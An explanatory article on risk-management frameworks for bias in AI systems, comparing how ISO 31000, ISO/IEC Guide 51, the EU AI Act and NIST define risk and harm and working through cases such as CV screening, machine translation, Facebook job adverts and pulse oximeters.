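# Risk management frameworks for bias in AI systems

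## What do bias, harm and risk mean?

Risk management means systematically finding out what could go wrong with an activity, judging how much it would matter, and doing something about it. For bias in artificial intelligence (AI), it means looking for ways a system treats some people differently from others, working out what damage could follow, and deciding what has to change, both before and during the system's use. Employers, lenders, hospitals and public authorities use AI systems to help decide who gets jobs, loans, treatment and public services, and regulators increasingly expect these organisations to handle bias this way.

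Most of these systems use machine learning. Developers collect past examples instead of writing out rules. Each example has features, such as a person's income, and a label, such as whether that person repaid a loan. Developers then fit a model, a mathematical function that predicts the label from the features, and apply it to people who were not in the data.

### Bias, and what it is not

The standard technical definition of bias comes from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish standards for industry. Their 2021 technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027) defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". The difference must be systematic, such as a pattern of odd rejections rather than a single one. Treatment includes perceiving, representing and predicting as well as deciding.

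Bias under this definition is not necessarily a fault. Some bias is necessary for a system to do its job, since a lender's model that treated every applicant alike would give them all the same answer. Other bias is accidental and harmless. ISO/IEC give the example of a self-driving car that regularly mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants, which makes no difference as long as the car avoids both. Developers can also add bias on purpose, for instance to offset one gender's long under-representation in a profession, as reflected in a hiring tool's data.

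In everyday use, "bias" has a more negative meaning than in the neutral definition. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) that no single definition of bias is universally accepted, and that the word commonly refers to unfair, prejudiced or systematically incorrect results. By that meaning, "harmless bias" is almost a contradiction. The neutral definition is more useful for risk management because people can agree that a difference exists before they debate whether it is bad.

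Bias in this sense is easy to confuse with statistical bias and prejudice. Statistical bias is a consistent numerical offset between an estimate and the true value. A model that overestimates everybody's chance of repaying a loan by the same amount has statistical bias, yet it may treat all groups the same. Prejudice is an attitude that a person holds. It can get into a system, for example through a manager's ratings of past staff, but a model can also treat groups differently when nobody involved was prejudiced. ISO/IEC mention failing sensors as one cause.

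Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion that depends on the characteristic, the setting and the justification. Sorting people by age may be unacceptable in hiring but essential in choosing a medical treatment. The law does not always require bad intent. *Algorithmic bias risk management guideline* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025), a handbook for the Estonian government, describes *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, an American lawsuit over a hiring tool. The applicant alleges both disparate treatment (being treated worse because of race) and disparate impact (a neutral-looking practice that harms one racial group more than others).

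ISO/IEC decline to define fairness because, they say, it varies too much between cultures, generations and political opinions. They do give two examples that show how it differs from bias. A university that hires mostly people with the relevant qualifications is biased towards them and can still be fair. Rejecting every candidate would be unbiased, but unfair to those who are qualified.

Organisations want to manage unwanted bias, meaning bias that the people responsible for a system, or the people it affects, have reason to remove. Most unwanted bias is unintended, but the two are not the same, although ISO/IEC come close to equating them by describing bias outside a system's objectives as unwanted for that reason. Nobody intended the car to confuse mailboxes with hydrants, yet ISO/IEC themselves treat that confusion as neutral. A landlord who sets up a screening tool to turn away families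 of a certain origin does intend the bias, and the families still have reason to want it removed.

### Where bias enters

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue that "the data is biased", the usual explanation when a system misbehaves, is too vague to act on. They illustrate this with two invented cases. In the first, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She retrains it with more records of women who had heart attacks, and it improves. In the second, a colleague's model rates women as less suitable for a job. He also adds more examples of women, but nothing changes because his labels are ratings that people gave to candidates, and the new ratings come from the same source and have the same slant.

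Suresh and Guttag follow a model from the collection of its data to its use and name seven points at which bias can enter. Historical bias exists before anyone collects data. An earlier version of their framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), uses the example of an image search for "CEO". Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so results that accurately reflect that share will show almost only men. Better data cannot correct this bias because the data are already accurate.

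Representation bias arises when the data contain too few examples of some part of the population. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled images, come from the United States and 2.1% from India. A model trained on ImageNet did worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. Even a sample that matches the population exactly can cause the problem. If pregnant women are 5% of the patients, such a sample gives a model few examples of them to learn from.

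Developers can seldom observe what they care about directly, such as good work or creditworthiness, so they use a proxy. Measurement bias occurs when the proxy is a poor one or works differently for different groups. For example, if a company watches workers at one factory more closely than those at another, it will record more errors at the first. A model that treats recorded errors as bad work will then give those workers lower ratings, which may lead the company to watch them even more closely.

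Two more kinds of bias arise when the model is built. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups in which the same feature means different things. HbA1c, a blood marker used to diagnose and monitor diabetes, varies in complex ways with ethnicity and gender, so a single model of diabetic complications may suit no group well, even if every group is equally represented in the data. Learning bias comes from training choices that widen a gap in performance. Bogdanov and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can influence the model. It can also weaken the influence of the few records that describe a small group.

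Evaluation bias is a fault in the test used to assess a model. Suresh and Guttag note that dark-skinned women's faces made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common test sets for facial analysis, so a product could do badly on those faces with little effect on its overall score. A model that passes a good test can still go wrong through deployment bias, when people use it for something other than its intended purpose. For example, a judge may use a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend to help decide the length of a sentence. Automation bias, the human tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over correct information from elsewhere, can make such misuse worse.

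These categories overlap, and one system can have several kinds of bias at once. Bogdanov and colleagues apply all the categories except learning bias to systems that use hand-written rules instead of machine learning. They add "design bias" for the mistakes and prejudices of whoever wrote the rules.

### Harm

Harm is damage to a person or group, including damage to health, livelihood or rights, though its scope is disputed. The least contested kind is allocative harm, in which a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job, loan or benefit. In 2020, after A-level exams were cancelled during the pandemic, the British exams regulator Ofqual graded students with an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results. Universities use A-level grades to decide whom to admit. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the algorithm lowered 40% of the grades that schools had assessed,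 and students from disadvantaged backgrounds fared worse.

Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, repeats a stereotype about it or leaves it out, even if nobody loses anything measurable. Suresh and Guttag cite a search engine that disproportionately showed advertisements about criminal records beside African American names. If a lender saw the advertisements and turned an applicant down because of them, that would be an allocative harm, but the advertisements demean the group even if no lender sees them. Representational harm is harder to measure than allocative harm, which is probably one reason it gets less attention.

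ISO/IEC add a third kind, unfair quality of service, where a system works less well for some people even though it withholds nothing from them. Their example of a bias that limits opportunities is a voice assistant that cannot understand people with speech impairments. How much this matters depends on the service, since a daily nuisance may be the only result with a voice assistant, while worse service from the heart attack model above means a woman goes home untreated.

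### Hazard, severity and risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm. The closest term in ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard numbered ISO 31000, is "risk source", and the Estonian handbook uses "threat". Unwanted bias in a model is a hazard. It leads to harm only when something else happens, such as an employer relying on the model's ranking to reject someone.

Most AI rules define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, although ISO 31000 has a broader definition that covers good surprises as well as bad ones. Severity is how bad the harm would be, including how deep it is, whether it can be reversed, and how many people it affects. Probability and severity need not be multiplied. In the grid that the EDPS reproduces for sorting risks, a harm of the gravest class counts as a very high risk even when it is unlikely, while a near-certain harm of the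 mildest class counts as a medium risk. Some risk nearly always remains after an organisation has acted, and this is called residual risk.

### The process, on a CV-screening tool

ISO 31000 sets out a process for managing any kind of risk, from warehouse fires to currency swings. ISO confirmed the current edition in 2023 and now lists it for revision. The standard is guidance, and organisations cannot obtain a certificate for following it. A company that wants to buy a tool to rank job applicants' CVs can illustrate the steps. The company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the firm that developed the tool is the provider.

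The company starts by establishing the context, which includes the jobs the tool will screen for, who tends to apply, which laws apply, and whether a recruiter will read every CV or only those at the top. At this stage it should also set its acceptance criteria, the limits it will later use to decide whether a risk may remain. For example, it might decide that the tool must not rank capable applicants lower because they took time out to care for someone. ISO (2018) recommends setting such criteria at the beginning and allowing for revisions. A company that waits until it has seen the results will be tempted to set criteria that the tool already meets.

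Next the company identifies risks. ISO/IEC describe a hazard that fits this case: a tool that favours years of continuous service automatically disadvantages carers who return to work, and a similar tool can mark down casual workers with many short contracts. This can happen even if the design never mentions carers or sex. The company should list the hazard even though it did not build the model, because ISO tell organisations to identify risks whether or not they control the source.

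In analysis, the company estimates how likely the harm is and how severe. It asks how often the system would rank a capable carer too low to be noticed, and whether the company is one employer among many or the main one in town. It also considers existing safeguards, and has to be honest about whether its recruiters really look at low-ranked CVs. These questions are ordinary, though measuring the gap between groups takes formulas called fairness metrics. In evaluation, the company compares the answers with its criteria. It may then decide to leave things as they are, study the matter further, act, or reconsider whether it wants automated screening at all.

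Acting on a risk is called treatment. The company could avoid the risk by not buying the tool. It could have the provider remove continuous service from the features, or reduce the consequences of a bad ranking by letting rejected applicants ask for a human review. It could share the risk through a contract or insurance, though a payout to the company would not help the carer get a job. Or it could knowingly keep the risk. Treatment can fail, and it can create new risks. Even after the provider removes continuous service, the tool may still favour applicants with recent training courses, which people on care leave seldom attend. The risk that remains after treatment is called residual risk, and the company has to record it and decide whether to accept it.

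The last step is monitoring. Applicants and jobs change, and the provider may update the model without much notice, so the company keeps checking for problems and returns to earlier steps when it finds one. ISO notes that the process looks sequential when written down but is iterative in practice. The company also consults people at every step. Carers and casual workers are the obvious people to ask, because they may spot a problem that the software team wouldn't think of.

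The process does not specify whose losses count. ISO 31000 concerns risks to an organisation's objectives, so a company whose only objective was to stay out of court could follow every step and consider only the risk of lawsuits. The EDPS assumes that the objective is to protect the fundamental rights of the people whose data the system processes. Other organisations have to add that objective themselves.

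ISO/IEC 23894, *Guidance on risk management* (2023), is the companion to ISO 31000 for AI. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), names it, together with a European standard still in draft, as a basis for managing risk throughout the life of an AI system. ISO/IEC 23894 copies the clause structure of ISO 31000 and in many places just refers the reader back to it. Its additions deal with issues specific to AI. Some systems keep learning after release, so an assessment can go out of date even if nobody changes the software. Affected people can help decide what counts as bias in a given system, as well as help find it. And because the technology is new, organisations may have little past experience to help them judge how likely a harm is.

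## Is bias a risk only when it causes harm?

Organisations usually record their risks in a risk register, which lists how serious each risk is and who has to deal with it. Anything left off the register tends to get no time or money, so a company that finds a bias in its system has to decide whether to enter it. A common view is that a bias belongs on the register only when it causes harm. Whether that is right depends on what "risk" and "harm" mean, and the main standards and laws define them differently.

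### Four definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is a deviation from the expected. The definition does not mention harm, and the objectives are normally the organisation's own. A hospital that aims to treat men and women equally well can therefore count a gap in their treatment as a risk before anyone knows whether it harms patients.

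Read literally, the definition also excludes bias that an organisation knows about and has planned for. If a lender expects its model to reject more people from one district, those rejections are not a deviation from what it expected. ISO adds in a note that a consequence "can be certain or uncertain", but it is hard to see how a certain consequence could be an effect of uncertainty.

Safety engineers use a narrower definition. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is written for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". This leaves out beneficial outcomes and an organisation's objectives. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether something sets it off, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

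The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, repeats the Guide 51 definition with only an added "the" and "an", as the text of Article 3(2) in the European Commission's *Article 3* shows. Older EU product law words the definition slightly differently. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, quotes a 2019 regulation that refers to the probability of "a hazard causing harm". The AI Act's definition does not mention a hazard. This probably makes little practical difference, but it suits bias, which often has several sources and cannot always be traced to one.

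The American definition combines the other two approaches. *Framing Risk* (2023) is a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. It defines risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the size of the consequences, good or bad, as in ISO 31000. When the consequences are bad, it measures risk by the likelihood and magnitude of harm, as in Guide 51. The harm can be to individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment or the planet. A company that follows NIST can therefore list a rejected applicant's loss and its own legal bill in the same risk register.

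This wording may change. According to the web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a revision is in progress, and in a July 2025 plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

### Which harms count

Guide 51 limits harm to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. That includes a heart attack that a model misses. But it excludes the loss to a qualified applicant who is turned down for a job because a hiring tool ranks her too low, since she is not injured and the salary she would have earned was never her property.

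An assessor could try to count a lost job as harm, because unemployment can make people ill and Guide 51 allows for long-term health consequences. But the risk register would then record a small chance of illness instead of the lost job, and an applicant who stayed healthy would not count as harmed. The list works well for the products that ISO/IEC use as examples, such as protective helmets and slip-resistant floors, but those products don't make decisions about people, such as whom to hire.

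The AI Act uses Guide 51's definition of risk but not its definition of harm, and doesn't define harm itself. However, Article 1 lists fundamental rights, along with health and safety, among the things to protect against "the harmful effects of AI systems", as shown in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, an unofficial copy of the Act's first chapter. These rights come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and include the right not to suffer discrimination. If the hiring tool ranks the applicant too low because of her sex, her lost job is within the Act's concern.

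It is less clear whether infringing a right is itself a harm under the Act. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" refers to serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, but for fundamental rights it refers only to "the infringement of obligations" that protect them. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) quotes a similar contrast in Article 7 between a "risk of harm" to health and safety and an "adverse impact" on fundamental rights. One could conclude that the drafters did not regard an infringement as a harm.

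The EU AI Act probably treats infringing a fundamental right as a harm in itself. Its preamble mentions harm to fundamental rights and accepts that harm can be immaterial. It also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and welfare, to manage risks to fundamental rights. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so many of those risks could not exist if infringing a right were not a harm.

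Including rights makes risk harder to estimate. An engineer can measure how often a machine guard fails and how badly people get hurt. But whether a hiring tool discriminates unlawfully may depend on whether the employer has a good reason for using it, which can't be determined from a failure rate. Gornet and Maxwell conclude that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because whether a right has been violated depends too much on context and needs a court's judgment. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* addresses the same difficulty with a framework that considers fundamental rights together with the legitimate purposes of providers and deployers and the cost of regulation.

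NIST avoids some of this trouble by giving examples of harm instead of a closed list. For individuals, the examples include damage to civil liberties and to economic opportunity, which covers the lost job. For groups, they include discrimination against part of a population, so an assessor who finds such discrimination has found a harm and does not have to show any further loss.

### The limit in Article 10

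Besides its general rules on risk, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for bias. The duty has a limit. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, Article 10(2)(f) covers possible biases that are likely to do one of the following:

- affect people's health and safety
- have a negative impact on fundamental rights
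- lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits

A provider then has to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it identifies.

Any one of these effects is enough to trigger the duty. A provider cannot ignore a bias that is likely to lead to illegal discrimination just because nobody will be injured or lose money. The duty applies before anything has happened, because the rule covers "possible" biases and "likely" effects. It does not cover a bias that is unlikely to have any of these effects. For example, a delivery robot that confuses two makes of bicycle has a bias in ISO/IEC's sense, but Article 10 would not require anyone to look for it.

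The rule emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. For example, if a system gives some workers low ratings, the company may watch them more closely and so record more of their errors.

The limit is a little circular, because a provider often cannot tell which biases are likely to affect people's rights until it has looked for them. In practice it has to search fairly widely and then judge what it finds, so the limit probably narrows what a provider has to fix more than where it has to look.

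The Act also gives little help with that judgment. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a handbook for Europe's national equality bodies, points out that the Act defines neither bias nor a risk of discrimination and does not explain how to comply with non-discrimination law. Providers are the first to decide which effects are likely, and they have an obvious interest in listing few of them.

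### Does harm have to happen first?

Arguments about whether bias without harm is a risk often mix up three claims:

- Bias is a risk only once it has harmed somebody.
- Bias is a risk only if it could harm somebody.
- Bias can be a risk even if no harm would follow.

Bias can be a risk before it harms anyone, because risk involves probability and uncertainty, which are about what may happen. A ferry with too few lifeboats is a risk to its passengers on every crossing, even if it never sinks. Harm that has already happened is an incident, and risk management uses it mainly as evidence of what could happen again. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data before they sell the system, which would be pointless if bias became a risk only after it caused harm.

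Bias is a risk before it causes harm, but this is easy to miss because organisations often learn about bias from complaints. A recruiter who has received none may conclude that their screening tool harms nobody. However, rejected applicants seldom know how the tool ranked everybody else, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that it is harmless. Lawsuits may add to the confusion, because people seeking compensation usually have to show what they lost. That is a sensible way to decide who gets compensation, but a company trying to prevent a loss has no reason to wait for it to happen.

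### The case for requiring possible harm

It is more reasonable to count a bias as a risk only if it could harm somebody. This fits the distinction safety engineers already make between hazard and risk. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a language model. The hazard is that the model's text encodes bias in ways that disproportionately harm or benefit different groups. The risk combines this hazard with a severity of "critical", a class that includes discriminatory harm leading to physical or mental injuries to several people, and a likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. The two ideas are hard to separate, though, because Khlaaf's description of the hazard already mentions harm.

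Organisations also have limited time and money. NIST warn that trying to eliminate all negative risk can waste scarce resources, and the number of possible biases to look for is almost unlimited. Suppose a company records six characteristics of each applicant and sorts each characteristic into four categories. That gives 4,096 combinations. Even if the tool treated all of them alike, testing each one with the usual 5% rate of false alarms would flag about 200. The company needs a way to decide which differences to pursue, and possible harm is the obvious criterion.

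Many real differences in how AI systems treat people are harmless or justified, such as using age to choose a medical treatment. Removing a difference also does not always help people. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) gives the example of a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use. A company that compared only the predictions would overlook the people who could not get one.

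This position also has philosophical support. In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off, and that harm matters more when it falls on people who are already badly off. His account is easy to apply to software because it does not depend on the discriminator's state of mind. An assessor can judge a credit model by who it leaves worse off and by how much.

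The difficult part of assessing harm is choosing what to compare a person's situation with. A biased tool may reject an applicant who finds a better job a week later. She is better off than if she had got the first job, but worse off than if she could have chosen between both offers. The same rejection can therefore count as a serious harm or no harm, depending on which comparison the assessor chooses.

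A larger weakness is that the test depends on how harm is defined. Requiring possible harm removes most hiring and lending bias from the register under Guide 51's list, but very little that anyone would call unfair under NIST's examples. Two companies could therefore both say that they manage only harmful bias and have registers with almost nothing in common.

### The case for counting harmless bias

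People who want to count bias as a risk even when no harm has been shown usually give one of two reasons, which are easy to confuse. One is that unequal treatment can be wrong in itself. The other is that the harm is real but too spread out or well hidden to trace.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman gives the best-known version of the first argument in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008). Hellman holds that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them, that is, when someone with enough power to put them down treats them as having less moral worth. Whether an act demeans depends on what it means in its society, not on what the person intended or whether anybody suffers as a result. For example, a head teacher can seat pupils by surname without doing anything wrong, but seating black pupils on one side of the hall and white pupils on the other demeans the black pupils, even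 if every seat is equally good.

Hellman's account does not depend on intention, so it can apply to a machine's output. It works best when people can see the output, as with an insulting label on a photograph. It is less clear what a hidden number in a credit model expresses to anyone, although thousands of people may be refused a loan because of it. Lippert-Rasmussen's account applies easily to the credit model but is harder to apply to an insult that leaves nobody worse off. Neither account implies that every difference is wrong. Most sorting demeans nobody, so even someone who agrees with Hellman can leave the robot's bicycle problem off the register.

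In *Harmless Discrimination* (2015), Adam Slavny and Tom Parr object that Lippert-Rasmussen's account cannot condemn discrimination that harms nobody, and that even when discrimination is harmful, the harm does not fully explain why it is wrong. Suppose an employer throws away a woman's application because of her sex, and a budget cut eliminates the job the next day. She has lost nothing, since nobody got the job, but many people would say the employer wronged her.

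A defender of the harm-based account can reply that the employer's habit is dangerous because it will deny the next woman a job that does exist. This reply may be unsatisfying as moral philosophy, since it doesn't explain what was wrong the first time, but it is usually enough for risk management. Software applies the same bias to thousands of people, so a bias that wrongs one person without harming them will probably harm someone else.

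The EU's Court of Justice faced the same question in *Feryn* (2008). A director of a Belgian firm that installed garage doors had said publicly that the firm would not hire immigrants as fitters because customers did not want them in their homes. A Belgian equality body sued, but it could not name anyone who had applied and been turned away. The Court ruled that the statement was direct discrimination even without an identifiable victim.

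*Feryn* clearly shows that nobody has to prove harm first. It gives less support to the idea that harm is irrelevant. The Court reasoned that such statements are likely to deter people from applying and so hinder their access to work, which is a possible harm to people nobody can identify.

The US Supreme Court considered a question closer to the philosophers' dispute in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024). Jatonya Muldrow, a police sergeant, said her commander moved her out of the intelligence division because he wanted a man in the post. She kept her rank and pay but lost a regular weekday schedule and the use of a take-home car. Lower courts rejected her claim because they did not consider the disadvantage significant enough. The Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer under the main federal law against job discrimination has to show "some harm" to the terms or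 conditions of employment, but the harm need not be significant.

Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result but would have dropped the harm requirement, because he considered a transfer based on someone's sex to be a harm in itself. He also expected the two approaches to give the same answer in at least 99 cases out of 100. The same is probably roughly true for AI, as long as harm includes small disadvantages. But *Muldrow* concerns intentional treatment of one employee, so it does not decide how courts should treat a hiring tool that disadvantages a group by accident.

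Another argument is that harm can be hidden. If a thousand women each lose a small chance of an interview, nobody can say which of them would have got the job. In the opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, Napolitano (2026) argues that people cannot contest what they cannot see, and that finding discrimination often depends on somebody deciding to look for it. This is a good reason not to demand proof of harm before acting. But it assumes that harm exists or could exist, so it supports treating bias as a risk when harm is possible. Only the argument that unequal treatment is wrong in itself supports counting bias that harms nobody as a risk.

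### Four cases

Suppose a company trains a model to rank CVs, finds in testing that it ranks women too low, and never uses it. In Guide 51's terms, the bias is a hazard, but the probability of harm is close to zero because nobody has been exposed to it. The objection that unequal treatment is wrong in itself also barely applies, because nobody has been treated unequally. The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

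Still, the company should record the problem. NIST points out that a risk can be latent at one stage and grow later. Another team may find the model two years from now and use it to save time, or build a new one from the same data. A sensible entry would describe the risk of such reuse, and its rating would change if anyone asked for the files.

Machine translation is harder to classify. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", so a system that translates into English often has to guess. Translation systems have commonly used "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses. Under Guide 51, this would not count as harm, except perhaps when it causes a mistake in a medical letter. On Hellman's account, the pattern may demean women if it expresses the idea that better-paid work isn't for them, though a single wrong pronoun hardly does so. An ordinary translation tool is not a high-risk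 system under the AI Act, so Article 10 would not apply.

An experiment suggests that gender bias in machine translation causes harm. In *What the Harm?* (2024), Beatrice Savoldi and colleagues asked 90 people to correct machine translations so that the gender was right. Correcting a text to refer to women took significantly more editing and time than correcting it to refer to men, which would also make it more expensive to pay a translator for the work. The extra work for each user is small and few would think of complaining about it, so before the experiment an assessor could easily have recorded that the bias would cause no harm.

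Suppose a city's benefit system overestimates the rent of tenants from one ethnic group and pays them €40 a month too much, while everyone else gets the correct amount. At first, only the city seems to lose. Two years later, the city notices the error and asks each tenant to repay €960, which many of them have already spent. The risk of this harm existed from the first payment, but an assessor who looked only for underpayments would have missed it.

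If the city never asks for the money back, the philosophical disagreement is sharper. The other tenants are no worse off than they would be under an accurate system, unless the overpayments use up a fixed budget, so a harm-based account gives them little to complain about. Someone who thinks unequal treatment is wrong in itself can say that the city owes people in the same situation the same help, whatever their origin. One difficulty with that position is that the city could satisfy it by cutting the extra payments, which would make some tenants poorer and benefit only the city. Under EU law, the difference in treatment could count as prohibited discrimination, in which case Article 10 covers it whichever view is right.

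Global Witness, a campaign group, tested how Facebook delivers job adverts by placing some without choosing an audience by gender and recording who saw them. In France, according to Napolitano, women made up 93% of the people who saw adverts for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw adverts for mechanics. Global Witness found similar patterns in the Netherlands, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, according to a report on the website of KVIA, an American broadcaster.

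Ruling on a complaint in February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had engaged in indirect gender discrimination when showing job adverts to Dutch Facebook users, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October 2025. The Dutch institute's rulings are not legally binding, and Meta rejected the French regulator's conclusion.

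Meta argued that its algorithm is designed to show adverts to the people most interested in them, and compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. The argument has some merit. Some of the difference may reflect what men and women click on, and the figures measure who saw the adverts, not how many women missed out on a job. But anyone can buy a sports magazine, whereas a Facebook user cannot ask to see the adverts that the algorithm has not shown her. Missing out on a job is also more serious than missing a discount on sports goods. If women click less on mechanics' adverts because the trade has long excluded them, an algorithm that follows their clicks helps to continue that exclusion.

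The regulators found discrimination without requiring any woman to prove that she would have become a mechanic. The case therefore fits poorly with the claim that harm must already have occurred. It fits the claim that possible harm is enough, but only if losing the chance to apply counts as a harm, which it does not under Guide 51.

### What each definition leaves off the register

The choice of definition matters most for people outside the organisation. The table applies each definition to some of the outcomes discussed above. The entries for the AI Act show which outcomes its definition of risk could include, whether or not the Act classes the system as high-risk.

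| Outcome | ISO 31000 | Guide 51 | AI Act | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model misses heart attacks in women | Only if it affects the organisation's objectives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A qualified applicant loses a job | Only if it affects the organisation's objectives | No, unless her health suffers | Yes, if it affects a fundamental right | Yes |
| A translation repeats a stereotype | Only if it affects the organisation's objectives | No | Only if it affects a fundamental right | Probably, as a harm to a group |
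| One group receives too much benefit | Yes, if the city has a budget to keep | No | Yes, if it is unlawful discrimination | Yes, as a loss to the city |
| The company pays a fine for discrimination | Yes | No | No | Yes |

NIST's approach leaves the least off the risk register, so the register can become very long. Guide 51 leaves off nearly all the harms that make people worry about bias in hiring and lending. The AI Act keeps those harms, but someone has to recognise that a right is at stake, which is easiest for familiar characteristics such as sex and ethnic origin. Bias against a group the law does not protect, such as people with old phones, may go unnoticed.

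The most workable rule is to enter a bias in the risk register if it could plausibly harm someone or infringe a right, even if nobody has complained. Harm here includes lost opportunities and demeaning treatment as well as injuries. An organisation that leaves a bias off the register should note why. As the translation experiment shows, "no harm" can easily mean that nobody has measured the harm.

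Companies that already keep an ISO 31000 register need a separate rating for how badly a bias would affect people, because such a register normally rates a risk by how badly it would affect the company. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, expressly excludes risks faced by organisations. Mittelstadt notes that international ISO/IEC standards, unlike the European ones written for the AI Act, do not have to address fundamental rights.

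## Is a biased system an unsafe one?

Engineers define safety in terms of risk. Guide 51 defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. No product is free of all risk, so a kitchen knife counts as safe even though some owners will cut themselves with it.

By this definition, a biased system is unsafe if the bias creates an intolerable risk of harm, so the answer again depends on which harms count. Under Guide 51's narrow list, bias is a safety problem if it makes a machine injure more members of one group, but not if it makes them lose jobs. The AI Act covers both harms but lists safety and fundamental rights separately, so under the Act a lost job is more a risk to rights than to safety. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, "AI safety" mostly means preventing catastrophes,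 such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

### Pulse oximeters

Pulse oximeters have one of the best-measured biases that can injure people. These devices clip onto a fingertip and shine light through it to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, but skin pigment interferes with the light. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* showed in experiments on live pigs that pigment makes the red-light signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen. This measurement bias arises in the device itself, without any AI, but an AI model that uses oximeter readings could inherit it.

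Many older studies compared ethnic groups, but ethnicity is a rough guide to skin tone. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) measured skin tone directly with a handheld instrument. It tested five cheap fingertip oximeter models that the English health service had given to Covid patients to use at home. The researchers compared readings from 903 adults in 24 intensive care units with blood samples taken at the same time.

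For the same true oxygen level, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin. Even a difference this small can matter, because patients and doctors act on cut-offs. The health service told patients at home to seek help if the reading was 94% or lower. If two patients both have a true level of 92%, but the oximeter shows 94% for one and 95% for the other, only the first would be advised to seek help.

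Martin and colleagues counted how often each pulse oximeter model showed a blood oxygen level above 94% when the true level was 92% or lower. Depending on the model, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for lighter skin and in 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin. False alarms were less common on darker skin. The patients were critically ill, and poor circulation can make the bias worse, so the gap may be different for people at home.

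It is harder to show that these errors injure people. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) draws on records of Covid patients from a network of 186 American hospitals. Among 8,635 patients whose oximeter readings looked acceptable on admission, black patients had 46% higher odds than white patients of a low oxygen level that the oximeter missed. Patients whose need for treatment was missed this way waited a median of 7.3 hours for Covid drugs, compared with 6.5 hours for those whose need was clear. The patients whose need was missed also had 2.4 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days, but were not significantly more likely to die.

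Among patients whose oximeter had made the error, the delay and the readmissions did not differ significantly by race. The bias therefore seems to harm black patients mainly by exposing more of them to the error. The study left out anyone who never had a blood test, and those patients may have fared worse. A review of the wider evidence, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that missed low oxygen is probably more common in black patients, but that there were too few comparable studies to firmly establish whether its effects on health differ by race.

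Without waiting for that evidence, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect pulse oximeter readings. The FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), issued that January, recommends testing new oximeters on at least 150 healthy people, with at least a quarter of them in each of three skin-tone groups. The ISO standard that applied at the time required only ten people and did not require manufacturers to consider skin tone. The FDA also said it would generally take no more than 30 days to review new labels for oximeters already on sale, if there was evidence that the devices performed comparably across skin tones.

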